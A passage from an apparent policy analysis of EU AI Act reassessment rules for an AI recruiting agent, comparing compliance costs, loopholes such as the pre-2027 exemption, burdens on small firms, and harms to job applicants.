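Companies would also be tempted to write vague change plans. An entry for one well-defined tool saves €3,000, but an entry for "recruitment data sources" that covers ten tools would save €30,000 for about the same effort. A company would probably not think of this as cheating, since vague wording also saves its engineers work.

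*Red Teaming AI Policy* predicts how companies might avoid the AI Act, and acknowledges that little avoidance has been documented so far. It includes only tactics that would be lawful and worth the money. The second condition depends on the cost of compliance, and the paper cites older estimates of up to €400,000 per system. Few companies would redesign a product to avoid a €3,000 reassessment, but many might do so to avoid a €300,000 bill.

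#### Ignoring the rule

A company could also skip the reassessment. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026) puts the maximum fine for breaching the high-risk requirements at €15 million. The alternative limit of 3% of worldwide turnover, described earlier, also applies.

The recruiting company has a turnover of €5 million, so its maximum fine is €150,000. Skipping a €3,000 reassessment would save it money on average if the chance of a maximum fine were below 2%. For a company with a turnover of €2 billion, the maximum is €60 million, and skipping would save money on average only if the chance were below 1 in 20,000. Authorities can impose less than the maximum, which weakens the deterrent for both companies. A small company may worry more about losing customers than about the fine.

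### Agents already on the market in December 2027

The incentive to avoid a significant change is strongest for agents already on the market before 2 December 2027, because Article 111(2) exempts them from the AI Act until their designs change significantly. (The ban on certain AI practices applies to them regardless.)

According to recital 39 of the Digital Omnibus, once one unit has been lawfully supplied, the exemption also covers later units of the same type and model. If the company sold its agent to a single employer in November 2027, it could sell the same design to hundreds more in the following years without a conformity assessment. The recital's term for this is a "grace period", but only systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline, in August 2030.

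This gives companies a reason to release products early and then avoid changing them. The company might release an agent in autumn 2027 with an email sender, write access and a social media search already built in, because functions that exist before the deadline don't count as later changes. Afterwards, the first significant change would trigger the whole high-risk regime at once. By the industry's figures, that change could cost €319,000 or more, over a hundred times as much as a reassessment for a tool.

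Few agents could keep the exemption for long without giving up a lot. If six of the 40 yearly changes raise risk, and a change that raises risk counts as significant, the agent would lose its exemption after about two months. To keep it, the company would have to forgo three new models, two tools and one permission every year. The company also could not rely on a change plan in the usual way, because the agent never had a conformity assessment that could cover one. Even if the company changed nothing, its supplier might retire the model.

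The threshold therefore determines how long the exemption lasts. If only changes above a compute threshold counted as significant, the agent could gain any number of tools and remain exempt permanently. If every change counted, the company would lose the exemption by correcting a spelling mistake, so it would have a strong reason not to fix anything. The article refers to "significant changes", which rules out treating every change as significant, although the recital says that the design must remain "unchanged".

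A fair argument for giving older systems some protection is that a company that built its product before the standards existed may be unable to produce the required evidence without rebuilding it, and its customers would lose a system they rely on. This supports giving the company extra time, which the public-sector deadline also does, but it doesn't explain why a private employer should be able to buy a new copy of an unassessed agent in 2035. A competitor that enters the market in 2028 has to pay for an assessment, while the older company has a cost advantage as long as it avoids improving its product.

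### Small companies, large companies and applicants

Under the risk rule, handling the year's 40 changes takes about 1,465 hours, or roughly three-quarters of one full-time job. Reassessing every unplanned change takes 2,800 hours, or 1.4 full-time jobs. Either would be a noticeable burden for a company with ten employees, especially if its best engineer did the work.

| | Small company | Large company |
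|---|---|---|
| Yearly turnover | €5 million | €2 billion |
| High-risk agents | 1 | 50 |
| Cost of the risk rule | €60,600 | €3.03 million |
| Share of turnover | 1.2% | 0.15% |

The large company's real share would probably be lower still, because it can use the same test software, document templates and lawyers for all its agents. The saved snapshots and automatic drift alerts that Nannini and colleagues recommend also take about as much work to set up for a product with ten customers as for one with a thousand. According to the OECD article, putting a single technical standard into practice can take 6–12 months, and the standards bodies were planning about 35.

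Vague rules make this worse because they require legal judgement instead of routine checks. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* notes that small companies and individual developers often lack the expertise to interpret legal terms. Companies have begun to use automated compliance checkers as a cheaper substitute for that expertise. A checker could easily match a tool against a list, but judging whether the tool raises risk requires knowledge of the particular agent.

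In the Digital Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council allowed all small and medium-sized companies to use a simplified quality management system, which had been available only to the very smallest. The European Commission estimates that simplified documentation would save slightly larger companies €2,000 per system. A similar saving would cut the cost of a full reassessment from €12,000 to €10,000, but it would do little to reduce the cost of deciding when one is necessary.

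#### The cost of missing a harmful change

The risk rule costs the company €59,000 more than the compute rule, but it could prevent harm to applicants. The agent handles 480,000 applications a year. Suppose one of the risky changes would wrongly keep 1 in every 1,000 applicants off a shortlist, and a reassessment would catch this. Under the compute rule, the change would go ahead without a reassessment, and 480 people would lose their chance of an interview over a year. The extra cost of the risk rule is about €123 for each of those people.

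The case is weaker if such changes are rare. If one happens every ten years, the cost rises to about €1,230 per person. If one in five of those people would have been hired from the shortlist, the cost is about €6,150 per lost job, still well below a year's pay in most jobs. The case would also be weaker if reassessments often missed the fault, or if employers noticed it within weeks anyway.

The strictest rule, reassessing all unplanned changes, costs €51,400 more than the risk rule and adds 15 reassessments, all for changes the company has judged harmless. The extra money protects applicants only if some of those judgements are wrong. If the company's screening let through one harmful change of this size every year, the extra cost would be €107 per person protected, which is as good value as the risk rule. If the screening were reliable, applicants would gain nothing and would wait longer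 for improvements.

The choice between these two rules depends largely on how often companies misjudge their own changes. Authorities could estimate this by reassessing a random sample of changes that companies had classified as harmless. At €3,000 each, 100 checks would cost €300,000. If they found no mistakes, the true error rate would probably be below about 3%.

Assessment may also bring a company benefits that the totals leave out. EPRS cites work by Väyrynen and colleagues, who argue that the AI Act provides "guardrails, not barriers" and could increase public trust and legal clarity. An employer that fears a discrimination claim might well pay more for a recruiting agent with up-to-date evidence. Whether enough employers would do so to cover €60,600 a year is unknown, and a small company would have to spend the money before finding out.
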